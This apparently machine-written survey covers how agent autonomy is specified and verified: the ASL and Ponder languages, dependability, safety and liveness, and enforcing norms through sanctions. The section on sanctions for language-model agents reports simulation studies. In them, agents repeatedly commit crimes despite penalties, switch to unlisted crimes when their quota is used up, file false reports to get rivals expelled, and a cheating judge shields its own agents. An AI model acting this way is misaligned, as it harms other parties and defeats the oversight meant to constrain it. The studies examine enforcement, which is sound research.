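# Agent Autonomy as a Specified and Verified Property of Dependable Software

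## Autonomy, dependability and the kinds of evidence for them

In computer science, an agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Some agents are short programs in which a reader can inspect every rule. Many newer ones choose their actions with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, whose workings nobody can read the way they would read a program. An agent's autonomy is the choice of actions that people leave to it under stated conditions. Dependability is an older engineering term for a system's ability to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Research on specified and verified autonomy combines the two by studying how to write down what an agent is free to do and how to show that it keeps to that specification.

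Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, compared six languages by writing the same small agent in each, a seller of oranges. The agent starts with 1,000 oranges, a minimum price of 1 euro and a maximum of 2. When a buyer proposes a quantity and a price, the agent accepts if it has the stock and the price is at least 2 euros. It refuses if the stock is short or the price is 1 euro or less. Otherwise, it replies with the mean of the buyer's price and 2 euros, so an offer of 1.50 draws a counter-offer of 1.75. This agent has little or no autonomy, since the rules determine every reply. It would have some if the owner replaced the last rule with one that let it choose whether to accept, refuse or haggle when the price is between 1 and 2 euros.

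### The argument from legal responsibility

Weiss, Fischer and colleagues (2006), in *Operational modelling of agent autonomy*, gave an explanation of why so little software had autonomy of this kind that was more legal than technical. They granted that the theory had come a long way and that several new kinds of computing, such as processors embedded in everyday surroundings, seemed to call for software that acts alone. But they wrote that autonomy as a property of working software was "still miles away from implementation", because designers or users are legally responsible for what the software does. Someone who will have to honour an agent's bad contracts has good reason not to let it sign any unless they can establish beforehand what it will and won't sign. Autonomy would therefore have to wait for rigorous modelling and verification. Their first step was ASL, a formal language for stating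 what agents may and must do.

The 2005 argument is only half right as a forecast, and some of the better evidence comes from unmanned military vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a US Defense Science Board task force, found that the armed services were making too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. It listed distrust among commanders and operators as one obstacle, which fits the argument, although the distrust was about whether the machines would work rather than who would pay. But the report also said that the autonomous systems then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because they were needed for the wars of the time, so people do hand over decisions without verification when the need is urgent. The argument is stronger as a claim that a responsible person should have that verification first.

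### Where the autonomy is

Weiss and colleagues treat autonomy as the freedom a specification leaves to the agents, not as a quantity that an agent contains. A specification in their language lists activities, the norms on those activities (permissions, obligations and interdictions), and how carrying out one activity changes the norms on others. In the orange example, autonomy is the range between 1 and 2 euros.

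The more familiar view treats autonomy as a property of the agent as a whole. The classical definition, which Mascardi and colleagues take from Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, requires that a system can act without direct intervention by humans or other agents and that it controls its own actions and internal state. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects that humans fail this test because nobody fully controls their internal state, yet nobody seriously doubts that people have some autonomy. The definition is also loose enough that its proponents accept a thermostat as an autonomous agent.

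In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher keep the global view but define autonomy more narrowly. An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. They distinguish this from only following a script or adapting to the surroundings. Their example is a legged robot walking in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. If it takes shorter steps on the ice, it is adapting, but it would count as autonomous only if it could also leave its line to look at something of interest. They concede that the boundary is often hard to draw, particularly if the definition must not depend on how the system works inside.

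Sanchis instead defines autonomy separately for each attribute of an agent, such as mobility. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using that attribute, so that the same inputs can lead to different choices at different times, and can change policy while it runs. Sanchis built such an agent for a network of Linux machines, where it moved from host to host and collected the names of the users logged in. One component picked a travel policy by rule, either a random next host or a circular tour. A random component then kept that choice, forced the random policy, or cancelled travel, which ended the run. The agent was autonomous with regard to mobility but not perception, for which it had a single fixed procedure.

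Unlike Weiss and colleagues, Sanchis locates freedom in a mechanism inside the agent and makes unpredictability part of its meaning. According to the paper, the random component shields the agent from recurring commands of any kind. A wholly deterministic orange seller with a wide price band would therefore be autonomous in the Weiss sense but not in the Sanchis sense. The Weiss sense is the useful one for a person who is accountable for the sales, because the owner can widen or withdraw the band without examining or changing the agent's internals, and the band means the same thing when a language model does the haggling.

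Recent writing on language-model agents has moved in this direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes autonomy a design decision. Autonomy and ability can therefore vary separately. An agent with many powerful tools may stop for approval before each use, while a much simpler one runs all day in the background, unsupervised. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most existing evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs, not how much anyone has entrusted to it.

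### The objection that autonomy is no property of software

All these definitions attach autonomy to the software, whether to the whole agent, to one part of it or to the rules that govern it. The Defense Science Board task force considered that a mistake. It had watched the services, and even groups within one service, spend heavily on competing definitions, and it concluded that the definitions failed because they treated autonomy as a "widget", a discrete component to add to a vehicle. In its view, autonomy is a capability of the larger system of people and machines, and how useful a given capability is depends on the mission, the surroundings, the users and the vehicle together. A mission also consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour between human and computer, and these divisions shift as the mission goes on, so there may be no answer to how autonomous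 the vehicle is.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues developed the task force's findings more systematically in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They wrote in support of the report, so the two texts are not independent results. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is a machine's capability to look after itself, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. NASA gave the early Mars rovers less self-directedness than their self-sufficiency could have supported. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite is over-trust, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation beyond its competence. That competence depends on where the machine is. A household thermostat works well unsupervised indoors, but not if it is mounted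 outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that autonomy is an idealised description of interactions between a machine, its work and its situation.

The point about vehicles also applies to software. If a frost doubles the wholesale price of oranges overnight, the selling agent will lose money on most of its sales, even though its code and price band have not changed.

Even if all of this is true, the owner can still specify autonomy as a relation: this agent may take this action, under this condition, on this person's authority. The specification then includes the setting as a condition and the people as holders of authority. Work by Castelfranchi and Falcone is a precedent, which Sanchis summarises as the autonomy of an agent X from an agent Y about a goal B. The seller then has autonomy from the owner about prices between 1 and 2 euros as long as the wholesale price stays below, say, 80 cents.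 After the frost, the permission lapses and the owner decides again.

The critics of levels of autonomy in effect recommend specifying autonomy instead. The Defense Science Board task force recommended that designers explicitly allocate functions and responsibilities between human and computer, phase by phase, and it mentioned setting the permissible delegation of authority and the bounds on actions before a mission starts. Laws can also supply entries for such a specification. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated work, treats autonomy as a decision about the user's role, with the European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act among the rules that can reserve certain decisions for humans.

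The reply works only for self-directedness, which people grant and can therefore write down. It does not work for self-sufficiency, because permission does not make an agent competent, and somebody has to find out whether the agent is competent in a particular setting. People also cannot write conditions for circumstances they have not thought of, which is a problem because they most want agents where they cannot list the circumstances in advance.

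### What dependability requires

The vocabulary for finding this out comes from work on computer failures in general. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability in two ways, using definitions that grew out of a joint committee of two computing bodies in 1980. The first is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, with the emphasis on justification. The second, which serves as a test, is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A dependable agent may therefore fail sometimes, and someone has to specify how often is acceptable.

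Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and change. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. An agent selling oranges, for example, needs confidentiality to keep buyers from learning its minimum price. The attributes can conflict, as when an agent that halts whenever it is uncertain becomes safer but less available.

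Things go wrong, in this account, along a chain:

- A **fault** is the cause, for example a typing slip that sets the minimum price at 0.10 euros instead of 1.00. It can lie dormant for months while buyers bid high.
- An **error** is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to failure. When a bid of 0.50 finally arrives, the agent classes it as open to negotiation.
- A **failure** is the event in which the service that others receive departs from correct service. The agent sends its acceptance.

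The chain then continues outside the agent, because the agent's failure is an external fault for the warehouse program that receives the shipping order. But many errors never cause a failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, or a check may catch it.

Engineers deal with faults in four ways. Fault prevention keeps faults out through better languages and design rules. Fault tolerance detects errors while the system runs and recovers before they become failures. A monitor, which is a program that checks each proposed or completed action against a specification and may block it, is a form of fault tolerance. Fault removal finds faults and corrects them. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. Avižienis and colleagues group prevention and tolerance as giving a system the ability to deliver trustworthy service, and removal and forecasting as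 giving people grounds for confidence that it has that ability. The legal argument of 2005 needs both, because an agent that behaves perfectly is of little help to the person who must answer for it if nobody can show why it behaves that way.

### Why failure presupposes a specification

A system fails when it deviates from correct service, so failure cannot be judged until someone has defined correct service. This is rarely an issue for a payroll program, because each employee's pay has one right figure. An autonomous agent has many right courses of action, and people deploy it so that it can choose among them itself. If the orange seller sells a crate for 1.05 euros, the owner may be annoyed, but whether the agent has failed depends on whether its permissions allowed that price. Judging this requires a specification, which states what a system must, may and must not do.

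A written specification does not settle every dispute about whether a system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, and treat the specification as a description of that function which may itself be wrong. A system can comply with every line and still deliver unacceptable service, in which case the fault is in the specification. Often nobody recognises such a fault until the damage is visible. Avižienis and colleagues therefore call failures potentially "subjective and disputable", and identifying them may take judgment.

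There are therefore two kinds of checking. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what the people concerned need. If the owner's rules set the minimum price at 1 euro and an examination of the program finds no way for it to sell for less, the owner has verified that rule. If oranges now cost 1.20 euros to buy, the rule is wrong, but the verification is still sound and does not reveal the error. Usage varies somewhat, and in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper on robots and vehicles, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe validation as confirming that the finished system behaves as intended in its target environment. Their definition puts more emphasis on the product than on the specification. Both definitions involve a comparison with people's needs, which logic alone cannot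 determine.

Engineers can verify a system with or without running it. Without running it, they can prove theorems about the program, or use model checking, in which they build a model of the program's behaviour and search every state the model can reach. They can also test the program by running it on a sample of inputs and observing what it does, since trying all possible inputs is generally impractical.

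### Safety and liveness

Some requirements are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and others are liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. The type of requirement determines what a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results, can establish. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post about a specification language on the blog Surfing Complexity, uses the example of traffic lights at a road junction. The requirement that the north–south and east–west lights are never green at the same time is a safety property, and the requirement that a red light eventually turns green is a liveness property. One photograph of both lights green proves that the junction has violated the safety property. An observer waiting at a red light can never prove a violation of the liveness property, because the light may still turn green.

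(Safety in this sense is wider than the dependability attribute of the same name. "Never sell below 1 euro" is a safety property although nobody dies of its violation.)

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state for ever if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences, namely the executions that are in order. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ, and αβ for a finite sequence α followed by an infinite one β. Then:

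- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β. The violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ is in P. However badly things have gone so far, a good ending is still possible.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it. This is the set of executions whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. Let L be the set of executions that are either in P or outside P̄. The executions in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation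 of α lies outside P̄ and is therefore in L.

Safety and liveness are verified differently. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. A monitor that has only the trace so far can detect a safety violation as it occurs, but it can never detect a liveness violation. The usual solution is to add a deadline. "Green within two minutes" is a safety property, since two minutes of red are enough to show a violation. Somebody then has to choose the deadline and justify it.

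### Three claims and the evidence for them

With these terms it becomes possible to separate three claims that people tend to run together when they call an agent trustworthy.

The claim that an agent stays within its limits is largely a matter of safety properties and verification. A single trace can refute it, but establishing it requires an argument that covers every behaviour open to the agent. Without such an argument, the claim must be weakened to one about how often the agent stays within its limits.

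Autonomy requires that the agent keep the freedom its task needs. An orange seller that refuses every offer breaks no prohibition, and neither does a Mars rover that never moves. Liveness properties, such as a requirement that every proposal eventually gets an answer, catch only part of the problem. Suppose a badly written monitor blocks every price except 2 euros. Every sale still follows the rules and every buyer gets a reply, but the agent no longer has the freedom its owner granted. No single trace shows this loss, because it concerns what the agent could not have done. Finding it requires comparing the behaviours the specification permits with those the finished system leaves possible.

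Validation checks that the limits are the right ones, since they can be too strict as well as too loose. Avižienis and colleagues give an example from AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing air traffic control systems in the United States. The original requirement allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 changed that to 5 minutes. They class the unjustified choice of such a high requirement as a specification fault. The project as a whole failed and wasted 1.5 billion dollars.

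Some evidence for these claims comes from the specification alone, and some from the world outside it. Before any agent exists, a program can check norms written in a formal language for conflicts, such as a duty to answer every buyer and a ban on answering at night. Richer logics extend this analysis to deadlines, exceptions and what should follow a violation. Such analysis can show that a set of norms is coherent, but not that any agent follows them.

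The next kind of evidence is proof about agents whose reasoning is itself a readable program. Model checking can cover every choice such an agent might make, but only within a model of its surroundings. Fisher and colleagues point out that no finite model captures the real world accurately, so engineers must work with an abstraction that is likely to be wrong somewhere. A language-model agent's reasoning is not a readable program, so proof is limited to the ordinary software around the model, such as a monitor that inspects each tool call (the model's request to run a function that reads or changes something outside it). Such a proof concerns the limits on the agent and gives little evidence that it will do anything useful within them.

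Controlled tests run the agent as it is and measure conformance, the share of runs in which it breaks no specified rule, in the situations the testers thought to include. When the stakes are high, the acceptable failure rate can be too low to measure this way. For catastrophic failures in aviation, Fisher and colleagues cite a typical ceiling of one per billion flight hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Observing deployed agents and studying incidents reveals situations the testers did not think of, and is often how people first learn that a limit was wrong. However, nobody controls the conditions or sees everything that happens.

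Engineering practice comes last because it is where people decide which requirements to set, how much autonomy to grant and how much of the other evidence is enough. Certification by a regulator is the formal version of that decision. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, meaning that the law treats a certified system as safe enough at a risk the regulator has accepted.

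## A language for specifying autonomy and finding its conflicts

Anyone who specifies an agent has to decide how many choices to leave to it. *A Schema for Specifying Computational Autonomy* (Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß, 2002) describes two opposite mistakes. A specification that is too rigid takes away choices the agent needs, so that "objects are made out of agents". (In programming, an object is a component that simply carries out the operations other code calls on it.) A specification that is too generous leaves choices to a component that has no use for them, so that "agents are made out of objects". By this standard, the orange seller with a fixed reply to every offer is an object, while a warehouse program that may decide whether to ship a crate the buyer has already paid for has too much autonomy.

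Their remedy was RNS (Roles, Norms, Sanctions), a notation with which developers state how much freedom each agent has. It borrows from role theory in sociology. Agents take on roles, such as supplier or manager, and each role consists of activities. Norms attached to an activity permit, require or forbid it, and sanctions reward or punish what the agent then does. An agent can hold several roles, and agents that share a role can fill it differently.

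In one of their examples, a supplier is always permitted to deliver. If any other agent requests up to 100 units, the supplier must deliver them or lose its role. The request alone creates this duty, whereas in most agent communication protocols a duty arises only when the agent accepts. An assembly manager can also forbid the delivery of steel, under threat of a fine. If the manager does so and a customer then requests 60 units of steel, the supplier will break a norm whether or not it delivers. Nickles and colleagues admitted that RNS did not help developers find such conflicts, and they called this one of its two most critical deficiencies.

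### Roles, activities and norms in ASL

Weiss and colleagues presented the Autonomy Specification Language (ASL) in 2005. It keeps the ideas of RNS and adds a procedure for finding conflicts. Little later work built directly on ASL (the University of Bath's record of the chapter counts four citations), but the language is small enough to explain almost completely, and larger languages have the same difficulties.

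An ASL specification describes a role space, the set of roles open to the agents in one system. The running example is a supply chain with European and US suppliers, European and US assembly managers, and members of the board of directors. Each activity in a role has a list of status statements, each containing a norm, the condition under which it applies and, optionally, a sanction. The norm is a permission, an obligation or an interdiction (a ban).

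An independent status statement applies as soon as an agent takes on the role, while a dependent one applies only after an agent in another named role activates it. Designers can therefore specify in advance how an agent's autonomy may grow or shrink, and who may change it.

Most activities are basic, such as delivering goods or querying a database. Others, called activating and deactivating activities, switch dependent statements on and off. The US assembly manager has an activating activity called PermitDeliver, which gives US suppliers permission to fill small orders. PermitDeliver is itself subject to norms. A manager may always use it, and the board can oblige managers to use it when the economy is poor, with a bonus for those who comply. The manager thus has autonomy in deciding how much autonomy the suppliers have, which Weiss and colleagues call meta-autonomy. Managers can exercise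 it only over whole roles, so they cannot permit one reliable supplier to fill small orders without permitting the rest.

Request activities ask an agent to do something. They also determine when an agent breaches an obligation, which would otherwise be unclear because an agent is always failing to do nearly everything it could do. In ASL, an agent fails to carry out an activity when someone requests it and the agent does not do it immediately. Norms also apply to requests. A US supplier would have to fill an order for 1,000 units of steel, but a US assembly manager may not place one because the manager may request at most 200 units at a time.

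Anything that no active statement permits or requires is forbidden. Weiss and colleagues compare this closed-world rule to the secure design principles of giving programs as few privileges as possible and checking every access. The comparison is loose, because a secure system refuses an access that nobody has granted, whereas ASL only attaches a punishment to it. Explicit bans are still useful because they can override a permission or an obligation, while the closed-world rule applies only where neither is active.

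### The Deliver example

The US supplier's activity Deliver puts these parts together. A request names one of four materials (steel, silver, gold or platinum) and a quantity from 1 to 1,000 units, which makes 4,000 possible requests. Three status statements govern the supplier's response:

| Statement | When it takes effect | Norm | Requests covered | Punishment for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
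| Standing obligation | When an agent becomes a US supplier | Must deliver | 100 units or more | $500 fine |
| Manager's permission | When a US assembly manager activates it | May deliver | Fewer than 100 units | None |
| Board's ban | When a board member activates it | Must not deliver | More than 50 units of silver | Loss of the supplier role |

Sorting all 4,000 requests under these norms roughly illustrates the supplier's autonomy, but Weiss and colleagues do not measure autonomy this way. The count also gives an order that arrives every day the same weight as one that never arrives.

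At first, only the standing obligation is active. It covers the 901 quantities from 100 to 1,000 for each of the four materials, so the supplier must fill 3,604 of the possible requests. The closed-world rule forbids the other 396. The supplier therefore has no freedom, which makes it an object in the terms used in 2002.

Once a manager activates the permission, the 396 small requests become free, meaning that the supplier may deliver or decline. If the board then activates its ban on silver and the ban prevails over the other norms, the 950 requests for 51 to 1,000 units of silver become forbidden. The supplier must still fill the 2,703 large requests for the other three materials. The remaining 347 requests are free, covering 99 quantities of each of those materials and 50 of silver.

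| Active norms | Must deliver | Must not deliver | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing obligation only | 3,604 | 396 | 0 |
| Obligation and manager's permission | 3,604 | 0 | 396 |
| All three, with the ban prevailing | 2,703 | 950 | 347 |

The ban turns 901 of the supplier's duties into prohibitions but removes only 49 free choices, so it changes the supplier's conduct much more than its autonomy.

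### Finding the conflicts

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that the ban prevails. Without that assumption, a supplier that receives an order for 300 units of silver is both required and forbidden to deliver.

Weiss and colleagues define a potential conflict as two status statements on the same activity that carry different norms and whose conditions can both be true of the same request. The three types are obligation against ban, permission against obligation, and permission against ban. A clash between an obligation and a ban becomes an actual conflict when both statements are active and such a request arrives. A conflict involving a permission also requires that the agent prefer what the other norm rules out. For example, a supplier that is permitted to decline an order but obliged to fill it faces an actual conflict only if it prefers to decline.

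ASL is unusual in treating a permission as a grant of choice, which an obligation can take away. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, an act is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it, and a required act is normally permitted as well. Designers usually cannot know an agent's preferences in advance, particularly if another company built the agent, so it is safer for them to assume that every potential conflict will occur.

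In the Deliver activity, the board's ban can conflict with the standing obligation for 100 or more units of silver (901 requests) and with the manager's permission for 51 to 99 units (49 requests). The chapter leaves 51 out of the second range, although the ban covers every quantity above 50. The obligation and the permission never conflict with each other, because the permission applies only below 100 units and the obligation only at 100 or more. An obligation and a permission do conflict in PermitDeliver, because managers may always choose whether to use it, but the board can require them to use it when the economy is poor.

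A program can find all of these conflicts before any agent runs, because every statement that could apply to an activity is already in that activity's list. For each activity of each role, the program compares the statements two at a time, skipping pairs with the same norm. For every other pair, it tests whether any combination of values makes both conditions true. If the system has n activities, and no activity has more than m statements, this takes at most n × m² tests. The Deliver activity has three pairs, and two of them conflict.

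The time a single test takes may grow exponentially with the number of variables that the two conditions share. Deliver has only two variables and 4,000 combinations of values, so a program could try them all. Eight more variables with ten values each would raise that to 400 billion combinations. Good solvers avoid most of this work on typical conditions, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

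The procedure also misses conflicts that do not come from two statements about the same activity. Suppose two customers each order 1,000 units of steel from a supplier that has 1,500 in stock. The supplier must fill both orders but cannot, even though no two norms contradict each other. If the procedure finds no conflicts, the norms on each activity are compatible, but an agent may still be unable to satisfy all its obligations at once.

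### Deciding which norm prevails

ASL gives designers three ways to settle a conflict in advance:

- They can rank the types of norm, for example by putting bans above obligations and obligations above permissions. A complete ranking resolves every conflict in the system, but it applies the same rule to silver deliveries and to everything else.
- They can rank the roles, so that a board member's decision overrides an assembly manager's. Weiss and colleagues consider this the most natural approach, since human organisations work this way. It is no help when both norms come from the same role.
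- They can rank individual status statements. This gives exact control, at the risk of a patchwork in which bans win in one activity and lose in the next for no obvious reason.

The choice makes a large difference to what the supplier has to do. With all three Deliver statements active, the possible rankings lead to these results:

| Ranking | Must deliver | Must not deliver | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
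| Ban above obligation and permission | 2,703 | 950 | 347 |
| Permission above ban, ban above obligation | 2,703 | 901 | 396 |
| Obligation above ban, ban above permission | 3,604 | 49 | 347 |
| Obligation and permission above ban | 3,604 | 0 | 396 |

All four are coherent, but under the last ranking the board's ban has no effect, which the board presumably did not intend. Only validation can find this kind of mistake.

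Designers can combine rankings, but the rankings may then disagree and need an order of priority. In the chapter's example, the manager's permission should override the board's ban in the Deliver activity, while the board outranks the manager everywhere else. Weiss and colleagues therefore rank the two statements, rank the board above the manager, and give the ranking of statements priority over the ranking of roles. This settles the 49 smaller silver requests in favour of the permission. The 901 larger ones remain unresolved because the standing obligation belongs to the supplier role, which neither ranking includes. Ranking the board above the supplier as well would close the gap. A program that repeated the conflict check after applying the rankings would have found it. Experts missed it in an example with three statements, which is a good reason to automate the check.

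### Deterrence and the last sanction

A conflict-free ASL specification defines what a supplier should do, but ASL has no means of enforcing it. Weiss and colleagues hold that an agent with real autonomy can break norms, so norms can influence it only through its own reasoning about the sanctions. This approach relies on deterrence, whereas blocking stops a forbidden action from taking effect whatever the agent decides.

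Suppose a customer orders 100 units of platinum at a price that would lose the supplier $800. The fine for refusing is $500, so a supplier that cares only about money will refuse and pay the fine. If the designers wanted the order filled, they set the fine too low. Weiss and colleagues accept this reasoning, and note that for an agent that judges norms only by their consequences, a reward and a punishment for each activity would work just as well as permissions, obligations and bans.

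To set the fine correctly, designers need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. According to Nickles and colleagues, *Constraining autonomy through norms* (Lopez y Lopez, Luck and d'Inverno, 2002) examines what might motivate an agent to comply, and relies on assumptions about the agent's inner workings. RNS and ASL require no such assumptions. Designers can therefore apply them to any agent, whoever built it, but cannot tell from an ASL specification alone whether its sanctions will deter anyone.

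Sanctions in ASL are themselves activities. When a supplier wrongly refuses an order, an executive authority that constantly monitors all active norms requests payment of the fine, and the supplier must pay. Failure to pay is another breach that needs another sanction, so the chain has to end in a sanction that works without the agent's cooperation. Weiss and colleagues call this the grounding sanction, and their example is withdrawal of the role. They state in a footnote that they assume someone can always enforce it, and that control over any system with autonomous agents depends on it.

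Withdrawal of the role also limits the strength of the deterrent. A supplier can always stop paying fines and accept expulsion, so it can never lose more from a breach than the role is worth to it. The role may be worth a lot to an established supplier with years of orders ahead, but it is worth close to nothing to an agent that is about to leave the market or can return the next day under a new name.

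Expulsion is a form of blocking, since it works only if other programs refuse to deal with the expelled agent, perhaps because someone has cancelled its access key. If designers need a working block at the end of the chain, they might as well use one at the start and stop forbidden deliveries before they happen. For bans, this is often the better choice, because a fine does not bring back silver that has left the warehouse. But blocking does not work for obligations, because a program cannot make an unwilling supplier ship steel. In the Deliver example, 3,604 requests are obligatory at first, and the only remedies for a refusal are to punish the supplier or find another one.

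Sanctions can also change the norms. If a buyer fails to pay, the punishment may include deactivating the seller's obligation to deliver, as a reasonable contract would. But activation and deactivation apply to whole roles, so one buyer's default would release every seller from the obligation to deliver. Designers could avoid this by defining a separate role for each contract, but the specification would be much longer.

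### Sanctions on language-model agents

Agents built on language models can face much the same sanctions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including revoking an agent's access to certain tools and restricting its access to the network of other agents. Both resemble role withdrawal. It is less clear whether they would deter such an agent, because its conduct may depend more on its instructions than on the penalties it expects.

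Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared blocking with deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, and they had four crime tools: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In the blocking condition, a program refused all 124 attempts to use a crime tool over eight runs, and no crime took place. The program's design ensured this result, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues had designed the protocol behind the program, so the result demonstrates a mechanism more than it tests a hypothesis.

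The deterrence results are more informative. In these runs the crimes went through, but victims and witnesses could report them, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. In ten runs the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. After 49 of those sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, with a median delay of one hour of game time. Seven of the remaining eight came just before a run ended, leaving little time to offend again.

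This does not show that sanctions never work on such agents, because one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most about 69 points, less than the gain. By the reasoning behind ASL, a penalty that small should not deter anyone. It was not a grounding sanction either, since Anchor stayed in town after each penalty.

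The other nine agents showed some sign of deterrence, committing 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. However, their prompts also told them how certain proof was, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not separate the effect of the record from the effect of being told about that certainty.

In another of their conditions, a program allowed each type of crime up to a quota. In one run, agents that had used up their quota of intimidation moved on to punching. Blocking only a list of forbidden actions risks agents substituting an unlisted one. The closed-world rule, if a program enforced it, would prevent this by refusing every action not listed as permitted.

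In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested expulsion in simulations where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents in each simulation came from a model trained on good advice and secure code, and the other half came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report any other for breaking a norm, and the simulation expelled the accused at once. Expulsion, the last sanction, therefore always took effect, as Weiss and colleagues assume.

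In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the well-behaved agents were expelled nearly as fast as the others. Most reports in the fishing simulation were accurate, because an agent that shares a lake gains from reporting the ones that really are overfishing. Ye and Steinhardt then tried mechanisms that estimated each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best of these halved the expulsion rate for good agents at the same expulsion rate for bad ones.

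The judge's honesty matters as much as its care. In a further study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform and judged all reports. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. ASL's executive authority would hold the same position of trust. Deterrence works only if someone can enforce the last sanction and also establishes, accurately and honestly, which agents have earned it.

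### Ponder and the guarded target

Weiss and colleagues describe Ponder as closely related to ASL. Damianou, Dulay and colleagues designed it to secure and manage computer networks (*The Ponder policy specification language*, 2001). Like ASL, Ponder has roles, permissions, bans and obligations, but it places enforcement elsewhere.

Ponder's authorisation policies state what actions users or programs may or may not perform on which targets, and an access-control component on the target's own machine enforces them. If the silver ban were one of these policies, the warehouse's computer would block the release of the silver, whatever the supplier's reasons for requesting it. The monitors that check language-model agents' tool calls work on the same principle.

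The target of an action will not always enforce a ban on it. Damianou and colleagues give the example of test engineers, who must not disclose results to analysts during a test. The analysts would welcome the results, so their computers cannot be relied on to reject them. Ponder handles such cases with refrain policies, which the engineers' own side has to enforce. A refrain policy resembles an ASL ban without the sanction. Nickles and colleagues objected that an earlier approach by two of Ponder's designers made no provision for breaches because it assumed that agents always comply.

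In other respects Ponder can express much more than ASL. It can restrict a permission to the hours between 4 and 6 p.m., for example, or make a delegated right lapse after 24 hours. One role can inherit another's policies, whereas an ASL designer must repeat the duty to pay fines for every role that can incur them. Ponder also has meta-policies, which are rules about sets of policies. These can detect that one person is allowed to both submit and approve the same budget. ASL's conflict check would miss this because the two permissions cover different activities and don't contradict each other.

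Ponder is the better model for resources that somebody can guard. ASL is more useful where an agent can fail to do what it should, because its designers specify the consequences.

### No time and no formal semantics

Weiss and colleagues admit two main shortcomings in ASL, one of which is that it cannot represent time explicitly. Designers cannot give a supplier a week to deliver, limit how long the authority may wait before it imposes a fine, or make a norm valid only in December. As the language stands, a supplier breaches its obligation if it does not deliver immediately on request, even when the order is for 1,000 units of steel. Dropping the word "immediately" would be worse, because the supplier would then only have to deliver eventually. No finite trace can violate such a liveness property, so the authority would never have grounds for a fine.

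The other shortcoming is that ASL has no formal semantics. Its grammar is exact, so a program can determine whether a text is a valid ASL specification. But Weiss and colleagues explain what the statements mean only in prose, without mathematically defining which behaviours comply. Their explanations are clear enough for simple cases but leave others open. Suppose a supplier accepts an order for 80 units of gold while the manager's permission is active, and the manager withdraws the permission before the lorry leaves. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the delivery breaks a norm, and programs they wrote would then give different results.

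The conflict check works without such a definition because it only compares conditions, but model checking requires a definition of exactly which behaviours count as violations. *Specifying the Intertwining of Cooperation and Autonomy in Agent-based Systems* (Weiss, Nickles and colleagues, 2006) describes a related schema, RNS2, as formally grounded in deontic logic, but the same group left the semantics of ASL to future work. A designer can therefore check an ASL specification for conflicts but cannot use a model checker to find out whether an agent obeys it, which would require a language with deadlines and a formal semantics.

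## Rules with deadlines, exceptions and violations

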